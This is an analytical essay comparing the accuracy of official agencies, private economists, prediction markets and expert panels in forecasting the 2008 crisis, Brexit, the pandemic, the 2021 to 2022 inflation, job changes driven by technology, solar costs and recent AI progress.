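Surveyed economists and official agencies made errors of similar size in the shocks of 2008 to 2022, where they forecast the same quantity at about the same date. The shocks were the financial crisis of 2008, Britain's vote to leave the European Union in 2016, the pandemic, and the inflation of 2021 and 2022. We would expect similar errors from forecasters who read the same evidence when that evidence misleads them.

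Prediction markets are harder to judge because there are few prices to examine. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2012), in *Prediction Markets for Economic Forecasting*, noted that American regulators restricted these markets tightly and that economic forecasters hardly used them. Intrade, the Dublin exchange with the best-known recession contract, closed in 2013.

### The forecasts of February 2008

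The American economy went into recession in December 2007. The committee of economists that dates recessions did not announce this until a year later, so forecasters in early 2008 were arguing about a recession that had already begun.

CBO (2008) issued an unusual mid-winter update on 15 February. The job market had weakened since its last forecast, but the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates by 1.25 percentage points in January and Congress had passed about $150 billion in tax cuts. CBO judged that the rate and tax cuts would slightly outweigh the weaker job market in 2008, and raised its growth forecast for that year from 1.7% to 1.9%. It did not expect a recession, but called the risk elevated.

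The SPF came out the same week, and the Blue Chip average a few days earlier. The table compares them with CBO's forecast and the outcomes as the government now measures them. The SPF figures for 2008 and 2009 come from The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth*.

| Forecast made in February 2008 | CBO | Private forecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2008 | 1.9% | 1.8% (SPF) | 0.1% |
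| GDP growth, 2009 | 2.3% | 2.8% (SPF) | −2.6% |
| Unemployment, 2008 | 5.2% | 5.2% (Blue Chip) | 5.8% |
| Unemployment, 2009 | 5.5% | 5.3% (Blue Chip) | 9.3% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2008–17 | 2.7% | 2.75% (SPF) | about 1.5% |

The two columns are nearly the same. CBO was slightly closer on 2009, but the difference is small compared with errors of nearly 4 points on unemployment and 5 on growth.

The last row matters most for ten-year projections. Both sides expected the economy to grow by about 30% in a decade, but it grew by about 16%. The shortfall came partly from a recession that the economy never fully recovered from, and partly from a slowdown in productivity growth. CBO later dated the start of that slowdown to 2006, two years before either forecast.

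Unlike CBO, the SPF gave its readers probabilities. Its panel put the chance that GDP would shrink at 47% for the first quarter and 43% for the second. *Philadelphia Fed Survey Predicts No Recession*, a news report on the survey, noted that Goldman Sachs and UBS thought a contraction had already begun. The average of 1.8% did not show this disagreement.

### What Intrade's traders thought

Intrade's contract paid $10 if GDP fell for two quarters in a row during 2008, counting from the last quarter of 2007. In late January its price implied a 70% chance of that happening, according to Econbrowser's *Betting on recession*. The price had jumped as stock markets fell around the world, then dropped back when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly cut rates.

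At that point the traders looked better informed than the economists. But by 6 May the implied chance had fallen to 30%, according to Macro Market Musings' *No Recession in 2008* (2008), and Institutional Economics' *The Ever Receding Doomsday Cult Trade* still put it at about 30% in early July. GDP fell in the third and fourth quarters, and the contract paid out. The January price has a Brier score of 0.09 and the May price 0.49, so the forecast was much worse after three more months of information.

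The SPF's May survey allows an unusually close comparison with that price. The first estimate of first-quarter GDP had shown growth. Unless a revision turned that into a decline, the contract could pay only if GDP fell in the third quarter and in either the second or the fourth. The panel put the chance of a third-quarter decline at 28.7%, according to The Bond Buyer's *Forecasters See Chance for Negative Quarters*. Its implied probability of a payout was therefore at most 28.7%, and probably several points lower, since one bad quarter wasn't enough. The traders were a little closer than the economists, but both groups greatly underestimated the risk.

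*InTrade's Strangely Misnamed Recession Bet*, a blog post from August 2008, noted that economists had lowered their recession odds over the same months as the traders. It mainly criticized the contract's wording. The contract depended only on GDP, as published about three months after each quarter, and ignored later revisions. By that rule there was no recession in 2001, because the figures published at the time showed only one quarter of decline. Revised data later showed three in a row, but after further revisions the declines were no longer consecutive.

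Another contract shows how wording can make a price misleading. In January 2009, Marginal Revolution's *Worst News of the Day* (2009) reported that Intrade implied a 56% chance of a depression, meaning a fall in GDP of more than 10%. Within minutes, a reader pointed to an error in the rules. The exchange was going to add up four annualized quarterly growth rates. Four quarters at an annualized −2.5% would add up to −10%, although GDP would have fallen by only 2.5%. The traders may have priced the contract sensibly, since it could pay out without a depression.

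### How fast each side caught up

Unemployment in the last quarter of 2009 is a good measure of how quickly forecasters corrected their predictions, because several of them predicted it and the government barely revises the figure. The table lists their predictions by date.

| Date | Forecaster | Unemployment at the end of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | Federal Reserve policymakers | 5.3–5.8% |
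| Late October 2008 | Federal Reserve policymakers | 7.1–7.6% |
| November 2008 | SPF | 7.7% |
| 29 December 2008 | Intrade | 50% chance of 8% or more |
| 7 January 2009 | CBO | above 9% early in 2010 |
| February 2009 | SPF | 8.9% |
| Outcome | | 9.9% |

The policymakers' figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2008), the Intrade price from a list posted by the blogger skirchner (2008), and the January forecast from CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2009). Both SPF figures appear in the Philadelphia Fed's *Pessimism About Near-Term Growth Amid Deteriorating Conditions in the Labor Market* (2009).

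The date of each forecast explains most of the differences. The SPF panel raised its figure by 1.2 points between November and February, or 0.4 points a month, so publishing a month later was enough to make a forecaster look more accurate. Only the Intrade price is surprising, because traders could update at any moment, yet nine days before CBO projected unemployment above 9%, they thought 8% was about as likely as not. That contract may have had very few traders, in which case its price is weak evidence of what a larger crowd would have thought.

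CBO had been slow too. In September 2008, with the banking system close to collapse, CBO's *The Economic Outlook* still projected growth of 1.1% for 2009 and said it was uncertain whether the slowdown would count as a recession. Four months later, CBO projected that the economy would shrink by 2.2% in 2009. The SPF's forecast for 2009 fell from −0.2% in November to −2.0% in February.

Those last two forecasts are similar but rest on different assumptions. CBO had to leave out the coming stimulus, while nearly all the SPF panelists included it and on average thought it would add 0.9 points to growth in 2009. Without it, they would presumably have forecast about −2.9%. That would be 0.7 points lower than CBO's forecast, though the panelists also had five more weeks of bad economic news to go on.

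By November 2008 the SPF panel was fairly accurate about the recession's timing. The Bond Buyer's *Professional Forecasters See 14-Month Recession* reported that the panel thought the recession had begun in April and would last 14 months. The start date was four months late, but the recession did end in June 2009, as the panel's forecast implied.

The panel changed its estimates for the coming year by almost 5 percentage points but barely changed its long-run forecasts. Its forecast for ten-year growth fell from 2.75% a year to 2.56%, and its forecast for productivity growth fell from 2.0% to 1.9%. CBO puts actual productivity growth from 2006 to 2022 at 1.4%.

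*The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter, 2011), an account from within the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the staff's April 2008 forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was 4.4 percentage points too low. Past errors had suggested a 70% chance of coming within 0.7 points. If forecast errors followed a normal distribution, a 4.4-point miss would happen about once in 500 million forecasts. Two calm decades had probably given forecasters far too narrow an idea of what could go wrong.

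Potter also looked at the probabilities the staff gave to bad outcomes. They saw more than a 15% chance of a recession as deep as the real one only in November 2008. Potter thinks they had still taken the danger more seriously in April than the SPF panel did, but concedes that skeptics such as the economist Nouriel Roubini had judged it better than either. Without hindsight, a policymaker in 2007 would have had to choose Roubini from among many people predicting different disasters.

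### Recessions a year ahead

The failure of 2008 was typical. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions*, collected growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted 153 recessions, meaning years in which output fell, and checked how many the forecasters had predicted. The private-sector forecasts were averages of those collected by the firm Consensus Economics, and the official forecasts came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

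| Date of forecast | Recessions missed, private | Recessions missed, IMF | Growth overestimated by, private | Growth overestimated by, IMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 147 | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 72 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In April of the year before each recession, private forecasters predicted only 5 of the 153 recessions, along with 8 that did not happen. The IMF did no better. In October of the recession year, private forecasters still expected growth in 35 of the cases.

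An and colleagues considered whether forecasters miss recessions because they lack information or because they lack the incentive to predict them. A forecaster who wrongly predicts a recession may lose more reputation than one who misses it along with everybody else. But forecasters also underestimated booms, and their forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low in December of the boom year. Since predicting good news doesn't harm a forecaster's career, An and colleagues lean towards a lack of information. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis barely changed the results.

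Counting missed recessions somewhat exaggerates the failure. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of 3% growth and a 40% chance that output will fall by 2%. The average is 1% growth, so if the recession comes, it counts as a miss even though the forecaster had given it a 40% chance. CBO notes that the Federal Reserve has lately published its single most likely outcome, which here would be 3% growth, with no sign of the recession risk. This is a good reason to ask forecasters for probabilities, but it doesn't excuse growth forecasts that were almost 6 points too high.

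### Brexit

The two kinds of forecaster cannot be compared on Britain's referendum of June 2016, because they answered different questions. Gamblers bet on which side would win, while the UK Treasury estimated how a Leave victory would affect the economy.

On the eve of the 2016 Brexit referendum, betting odds implied roughly a three-in-four chance that Britain would stay in the EU. The odds reversed within hours as the first results came in, and Leave won with 51.9% of the vote. This miss alone proves little, since events with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time. But polls in the final weeks had been close to even, and bettors had evidently discounted them.

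In May 2016, the Treasury projected that a vote to leave the EU would cause an immediate recession, with four quarters of slightly falling output. It expected that after two years GDP would be 3.6% lower than if Britain had stayed, and about 500,000 more people would be out of work. Instead, the economy kept growing in the second half of 2016 and unemployment fell. The pound did drop sharply, as the Treasury had expected.

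Some of the conditions behind the Treasury's projection were not met. The Treasury assumed that the government would start the formal process of leaving straight away, but the government waited nine months. The projection also left out any response by the Bank of England, which cut interest rates in August. These are fair excuses for part of the error, though the Treasury had presented the recession as a consequence of the vote itself. Later research generally finds that leaving the EU made Britain poorer, but gradually, so the Treasury seems to have been most wrong about the speed.

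A fairer comparison became possible after the Brexit vote, when official and private economists both had to forecast growth in 2017. In August 2016 the Bank of England cut its forecast from 2.3% to 0.8%, and the average independent forecast also fell below 1% that summer. Both forecasts were too low, since growth for the year was just under 2% in the first official estimates. The Bank corrected its mistake within six months, raising its forecast to 2.0% by February 2017.

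### Unemployment in the pandemic

Every economic forecast for 2020 made before COVID-19 turned out to be wrong. In January 2020, CBO expected moderate growth, in line with the Blue Chip average and the Federal Reserve. Economists can't reasonably foresee a pandemic, so their forecasts from May, after the economy had shut down, are a more useful test.

CBO and the SPF published forecasts within days of each other that month.

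| Unemployment rate | CBO, May 2020 | SPF, May 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2020 | about 16% | about 13% | 8.8% |
| Fourth quarter of 2020 | 11.5% | 11.0% | 6.8% |

The economists were clearly closer on the third quarter and slightly closer on the fourth. Both groups were far too pessimistic about how quickly people would return to work.

CBO's longer-term forecast was even more pessimistic. *Highlights of CBO's Updated Economic Outlook*, a summary by the policy institute American Action Forum, reported that summer that CBO expected unemployment to reach 4.5% only in 2028 and not to fall below 4% within the decade. The rate fell to 4.5% in October 2021 and 3.9% that December, so a recovery that CBO had expected to take about eight years took less than two.

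CBO must follow current law, which explains some of this. It had to assume that the emergency aid would run out on schedule, but Congress passed large new packages in December 2020 and March 2021. The SPF panelists, however, could assume any policy they liked, and their forecast for the end of 2020 was only half a point lower.

Experience may have misled both groups of forecasters. CBO says that forecasters had repeatedly overestimated growth after recessions since the early 1990s, because recoveries had become slower. A forecaster who had learned from those errors would have expected another slow recovery in 2020. But the shutdown recession was different because millions of people were waiting to return to jobs that still existed.

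No good market price is available to compare with these forecasts. Intrade had been closed for seven years, and Kalshi didn't open until July 2021.

### Forecasting the epidemic itself

Epidemiologists have compared forecasts much more rigorously than economists ever have. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly predictions from more than 90 research groups and combined them into a single forecast. The groups all used the same format and predicted the same dates, so researchers could score every forecast on equal terms.

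Estee Cramer and colleagues compared forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States between April 2020 and October 2021 from 27 models whose teams had submitted regularly. Only about two-thirds of the models were more accurate than a naive model that carried the latest numbers forward. The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate, although a few individual models did very well for a time. Errors in forecasts made 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as in those made one week ahead.

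From October 2020 to March 2021, Nikos Bosse and colleagues asked about 30 researchers and volunteers to predict Covid-19 cases and deaths in Germany and Poland up to four weeks ahead. They compared the crowd's forecasts with those of two of their own epidemiological models and with a combination of all the other models submitted to a forecasting hub for the two countries. Forecasters scored worse when they gave wide ranges and when outcomes fell outside those ranges.

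In forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd's error was 11% smaller than the combined models' for cases but 26% larger for deaths. A plausible reason is that deaths follow infections by a few weeks in fairly stable proportions, which models can calculate well. Cases depend more on what people and governments are about to do, and human forecasters can take account of news such as a coming lockdown.

This is the best direct evidence from the four episodes that crowds and models are good at different things, but it is quite narrow. The crowd was small and overconfident, many of its members were experts, and the study covers one winter in two countries. Four weeks is also a very short horizon, and even forecasts that short had trouble with turning points. Velma Lopez and colleagues scored the American hub's predictions of cases and found them least reliable when case numbers were changing rapidly.

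### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

Inflation had been low for so long that forecasters mostly worried about it being too low. Every three months, Federal Reserve policymakers publish projections of how much consumer prices will rise in each calendar year. The table gives their median projections for the index they target, which usually rises a little more slowly than the better-known consumer price index.

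| Date of projection | Inflation in 2021 | Inflation in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| March 2021 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| June 2021 | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| September 2021 | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| December 2021 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| June 2022 | | 5.2% |
| Outcome | 5.5–6% | 5.5–6% |

Between March and December 2021, the policymakers raised their projection for the current year by 2.9 points but their projection for the next year by only 0.6. They accepted each new piece of data but treated it as news about a temporary shock. The shock did pass, but it lasted at least a year longer than they expected.

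In February 2021, the private economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters also expected inflation of about 2% that year. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) found that its own forecast, the Administration's and the Blue Chip average, all made at the start of 2021, substantially underestimated inflation over the next two years. CBO attributes this partly to the jump in oil prices in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

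Policy assumptions don't explain the miss very well. CBO couldn't include the $1.9 trillion relief package that Congress passed in March 2021, and critics of that package blamed it for part of the inflation. But CBO thinks many of the Blue Chip forecasters probably expected further legislation, and they underestimated inflation anyway.

Investors, who had a great deal of money at stake, did only slightly better. The gap between the yields on ordinary government bonds and on bonds that compensate for inflation is a rough market forecast of inflation. In March 2021 it implied that consumer prices would rise by about 2.5% a year for five years, or 13% in total. Prices had risen by that much by early 2023, with three years still to go. Snowberg and colleagues warn that these yields also reflect factors other than expected inflation, including what investors will pay for protection against it.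 The gap can therefore overstate or understate the inflation that investors expect.

Kalshi's traders have forecast monthly inflation figures at least as well as economists since 2022, but those forecasts cover only the next release. The exchange opened too late for anyone to compare its prices with the Federal Reserve's March 2021 projections.

### Seeing a break coming and adapting to it

| Episode | Official forecast | Crowd forecast | Outcome | Correction |
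|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis: unemployment in 2009 | 5.5% (CBO, February 2008) | 5.3% (Blue Chip, February 2008) | 9.3% | Official and private economists both caught up in the winter of 2008–09 |
| Brexit: the vote | None | About 75% for Remain | Leave | Odds reversed overnight |
| Brexit: UK growth in 2017 | 0.8% (Bank of England, August 2016) | Below 1% (independent average, summer 2016) | Just under 2% at first estimate | Bank corrected within six months |
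| COVID-19: unemployment at the end of 2020 | 11.5% (CBO, May 2020) | 11.0% (SPF, May 2020) | 6.8% | Both revised down as people returned to work |
| Inflation in 2021 | 2.4% (Federal Reserve, March 2021) | About 2% (SPF, February 2021) | 5.5–6% | Current year quickly, following year slowly |

Neither official forecasters nor the crowd anticipated any of these shocks. In the four rows that allow a comparison, the official and crowd forecasts differed by at most about half a point, while their shared error was between 1 and 4.5 points, so averaging the two would have improved accuracy by almost nothing.

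Forecasters also erred in both directions. They were too optimistic before the financial crisis and the rise in inflation, and too pessimistic after the referendum and the lockdowns. A crowd that predicts serious damage from a widely discussed shock therefore has no better record than an agency that predicts none.

Crowds adapt better mostly because they update more often. A market can move overnight and the SPF every three months, while CBO usually revises its forecast twice a year and BLS once. When many forecasters are raising their estimates by 0.4 points a month, a six-month-old forecast is badly out of date. But frequent updating can also make a forecast worse. In 2008, Intrade's traders could revise their forecast at any time, and they abandoned one that was correct.

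The revisions to long-run forecasts are more worrying for anyone who needs a forecast for 2035. In 2008, economists substantially revised their forecasts for the next few quarters but barely changed those for the next ten years. Federal Reserve policymakers did much the same with their inflation forecasts in 2021. Both groups recognized that something had happened but judged poorly how long it would last.

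## Who foresaw the effects of fast technological change?

A recession shows up in the data within months, but a new technology can take decades to change the number of people in an occupation. Forecasters have to judge both how fast the technology will improve and how fast employers and customers will respond to it, and they have sometimes got only one of these right.

### Occupations that shrank faster than BLS expected

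The number of photographic process workers, who developed film and made prints, peaked at 86,300 in 2004, so past data showed no decline. BLS nevertheless projected a fall of 23.6% by 2014, because digital cameras were already replacing film. Machovec and colleagues report that only 28,800 of these jobs were left in 2014, a fall of two-thirds, and 9,200 in 2023. BLS's projection was more accurate than simply extending the past data would have been, but it foresaw only about a third of the loss by 2014.

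The sharp fall in the number of telemarketers was foreseeable from past data. Their number fell by 37% between 1999 and 2009, yet BLS projected a fall of only 11% for 2008–18. According to Atalay, BLS then projected growth of 7% from 2010, perhaps because the recession had left the starting figure unusually low. Over both periods, their number fell by roughly half.

In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), Michael Handel took 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples of jobs at risk from robots and AI, and compared BLS's projections for them with what happened. The table shows some of these occupations.

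| Change in employment | 1999–2009 | 2008–18, projected | 2008–18, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% |
| Journalists | −20% | −6% | −28% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −36% | +8% | −21% |
| Heavy-truck drivers | −1% | +13% | +9% |
| Customer service representatives | +23% | +18% | +32% |
| Personal financial advisors | +87% | +30% | +30% |
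| Interpreters and translators | +193% | +22% | +49% |
| All 27 occupations | +8.5% | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| All jobs in the economy | +10.5% | +10.1% | +6.6% |

BLS was almost exactly right about the 27 occupations combined because its large errors on individual occupations happened to cancel out. For the 26 occupations with complete figures, the average miss was 14.7 percentage points.

Five of the occupations shrank by more than 20%: the first four in the table, and surgeons, whose decline began before modern AI. In all five, extending the change of the previous decade would have come closer than BLS did. Over the whole list, though, the same rule would have missed by 19.3 points on average, mainly because the number of interpreters didn't triple again. Without the interpreters, BLS and the rule tie at about 14 points. (The comparison is rough, because the figures for 1999–2009 leave out the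 self-employed and the official list of occupations changed in 2010.)

So a student in 2008 would have been right to distrust the BLS when it expected a long decline to stop, but wrong to distrust it when it expected a boom to slow.

### Does BLS understate change?

*How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2024) argues that BLS usually gets the direction of change right but that the mix of jobs has shifted two to three times as much as it projected. Technology produced the worst misses. For example, BLS projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 23%, but it grew by 553%.

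Atalay's results, from a different method, imply nearly the same factor. For 2010–19, his figures of 1.08 points of actual difference per projected point and an R² of 25.6% give

spread of actual growth ÷ spread of projected growth = 1.08 ÷ √0.256 ≈ 2.1

For the 2000s the same calculation gives 2.3. Actual growth rates were therefore more than twice as spread out as the projected ones.

Any forecaster with limited information should project less movement than will occur. Suppose five of ten occupations will grow by 20% and the other five will shrink by 20%, but nobody can tell which. The best projection for each is no change. If BLS had doubled its projected differences, its typical error would have been about 12% larger in both decades, which would have eliminated most or all of its advantage over assuming that every occupation grows at the average rate.

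Heppner's criticism is stronger where BLS set aside information it had. Secretarial and administrative jobs had long been declining, but BLS projected that they would level off. Heppner suggests that BLS should have to justify any departure from an established trend and publish ranges. The ranges would help most, because a reader who sees a single figure showing modest change can't tell whether BLS expects little change or doesn't know its direction.

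### The 47% estimate

The best-known prediction about automation had the opposite fault. Frey and Osborne, whose index Atalay later combined with the BLS projections, estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation within a decade or two. Newspapers and governments around the world repeated the figure, and other researchers applied the method to dozens of countries.

Frey and Osborne labeled 70 sample occupations with a group of machine-learning experts. They asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all the tasks of each job if enough data was available, and answered yes for 37. Their statistical model then gave all 702 occupations a probability of automation, and they counted every job in those that scored 70% or more.

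In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) found problems at each step. The group had labeled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their official tasks include interviewing staff and assessing how well an organization is doing. Frey and Osborne had described dexterity as an obstacle to automation, but in their results, jobs that required more dexterity had a higher risk. The share of jobs at high risk also depended heavily on the 70% threshold. Coelli and Borland calculated that the share would have been 64% with a threshold of 50%, and only 31% with a threshold of 90%.

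Between 2013 and 2018, employment in the occupations classed as high-risk by the 2013 estimates grew by about 7.4%, compared with 10.9% in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of personal care aides, one of the high-risk occupations, nearly doubled to more than 2 million.

The full set of probabilities predicted growth better than the high-risk label did. An occupation rated certain to be automated grew 6.6 points less than one rated safe, a statistically significant difference. But the difference shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer significant once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether a job was routine and whether it was manual or mental, two distinctions economists had been using for a decade.

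This seems to conflict with Atalay's finding that the index improved on the BLS projections. Both results can be true if the index mostly measures routine work, and in Atalay's data its correlation with a separate measure of routineness is 0.79. If so, BLS had given too little weight to how routine each job was, and Frey and Osborne had rediscovered the importance of routineness rather than learned something new about AI.

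Handel compared the 47% figure with the speed at which occupations normally shrink. Losing 47% of all jobs in 20 years would mean losing more than a quarter every decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations shrank that fast, and they had held 9% of jobs at the start. Handel would expect to see the effect of AI most clearly in the 10 occupations on his list that older computer technology had hardly affected, but these grew by 13.9%, twice as fast as employment overall. His employment data end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, so they don't measure the effect of language models.

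Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They were estimating what machines could do, but most readers took the answer as a forecast of unemployment. The researchers encouraged this confusion by adding that the occupations with high probabilities were likely to go "relatively soon". People make a similar mistake when they read the BLS projections as forecasts.

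### Solar power

In energy, official projections badly underestimated the spread of solar power itself. World solar capacity was about 23 gigawatts in 2009, when the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016 and reached about 1,400 gigawatts by the end of 2023. The IEA's main scenarios, like CBO's baseline, assume that governments keep to existing or announced policies. Subsidies in Germany and China went well beyond those of 2009, which excuses part of the error. But the IEA kept underestimating solar installations for years after those subsidies were in place.

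Cost projections also underestimated the pace of change. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections from models that economists and climate scientists use to study climate policy. On average, the models projected that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year in the 2010s, and none projected a fall of more than 6% a year. The actual rate was about 15%. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual decline cuts the cost by 23%, while a 15% annual decline cuts it by 80%.

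Errors about cost and errors about installations feed each other. According to Wright's law, a rule of thumb that holds for many manufactured goods, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^(number of doublings)

If r is 20%, a typical value for solar panels, growth from 23 to 244 gigawatts (3.4 doublings) would cut the cost by 53%, and growth from 23 to 1,400 gigawatts (5.9 doublings) would cut it by 73%. Cheaper panels then attract more buyers, so the next doubling comes sooner. A forecaster who underestimates growth will therefore overestimate future costs, and those high costs will seem to justify the low growth forecast.

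In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) tested whether human judgement does better than such rules. They compared experts' past forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from simple statistical models, some based on Wright's law and others on a constant yearly rate of improvement. Each model used only data available at the time. Overall, the models came closer to actual 2019 costs, but both the experts and the models underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think new policies and markets had changed the energy sector in ways that neither approach captured, so this looks like another structural break.

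Other recent energy forecasts overestimated technological progress. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a study of threats to humanity that also included many short-term questions about technology. The organizers' review, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, scored 38 of the 172 questions.

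Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines removed about 10,000.

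### The tournament's forecasts of AI

The same people greatly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved. The first three are scores on standard tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The last, achieved in July 2025, is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

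| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the Olympiad, a 2.3% forecast gives a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' 8.6% gives 0.84, which is hardly better. The four misses probably had one cause, so they shouldn't count as four independent failures. Language models improved faster than the forecasters expected, which raised the scores on all four tests.

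Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of the forecasts also improved accuracy a lot. But the typical individual forecaster did worse than two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The median forecast may have been slightly better than "no change", but it did not beat the trend rule.

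The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, which simple rules tend to predict well. It also found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the long-term risks. Policymakers therefore can't use the short-term scores to decide whose views about later decades to trust most.

### Newer forecasts of AI progress

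Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI every month. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers answers from 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists and 60 economists, in August and September 2025.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems with a reward of $1 million each. Spread evenly over 15 years, a 60% chance is only about 6% a year. In September 2026, a year after the survey closed, the AI company OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the problems, about the equations of fluid flow, which its AI agents had found.

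Other forecasters expected a longer wait. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for a result of this kind (cited in Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

By spring 2026 the panel had revised its views upward, but AI still advanced faster than the panel expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, in which participants predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies that task length doubles about every seven months.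 On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The superforecasters have changed their minds more than the experts have. They had been the more skeptical group in the tournament, but in 2026 they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. They also raised their rating of AI's likely importance to society in 2040 by about twice as much as the experts did.

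Some of the panel's most striking forecasts are hard to interpret. The median expert's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050, where AGI means AI that can outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. But the experts were forecasting when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, so the date is partly a prediction about the panel's own opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, its first account of the panel, because of confusion over a similarly worded question.

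Todd, a member of the panel, scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd would welcome the conclusion that these forecasts were too low, since he had argued publicly that AGI might arrive by 2030, but the institute's own results agree with it.

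A few forecasters did expect faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its writers, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were also somewhat too optimistic, because what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

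If 75% is right, *AI 2027* was closer to the truth about AI's capabilities than most of the superforecasters were. That is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on crowds, because many readers considered the scenario extreme in 2025. But it is only one of many scenarios that people have written about various technologies. Atalay recalls that in 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that self-driving cars would be widely available within five years.

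### From better technology to fewer jobs

The panel's cautious view of employment has held up so far. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and in October 2026 he saw none. These forecasters underestimated the technology but were right about its early effect on the economy. Earlier technologies show that technical progress and economic effects can be only loosely connected.

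| Technology | How fast it advanced | Employment in the exposed occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Digital cameras | Quickly replaced film | Fell by two-thirds in ten years, much faster than BLS projected |
| Self-driving trucks | More slowly than their developers predicted | Kept growing, as BLS expected |
| Automated financial advice | On the market since the early 2000s | Grew by 30% in 2008–18, as BLS projected |
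| Machine translation | Remarkable advances by 2015 | Grew by 49% in 2008–18, twice as fast as BLS projected |

A rough formula helps to show where the connection can break:

labor saved = share of tasks AI can do × share of those where employers use it × time saved on each

Suppose AI can do 40% of an occupation's tasks, employers use it for a quarter of those, and it halves the time they take. The time saved is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5%. If AI improves until it can do 80% of the tasks and nothing else changes, the saving is only 10%. If employers also use it for three-quarters of the tasks it can do, the saving reaches 30%.

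Even a 30% saving in labor needn't reduce employment, which stays the same if customers buy 43% more. Handel thinks automated advice may have had a similar effect by bringing in customers who could never have afforded a human advisor. He adds that employers often give workers new tasks when a machine takes over the old ones.

Frey and Osborne estimated only the first term of the formula, and the AI tests in the tournament measure roughly the same thing. There is less evidence on the second term. According to Todd, most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. So employers and workers also adopted AI faster than forecast, though from a low level.

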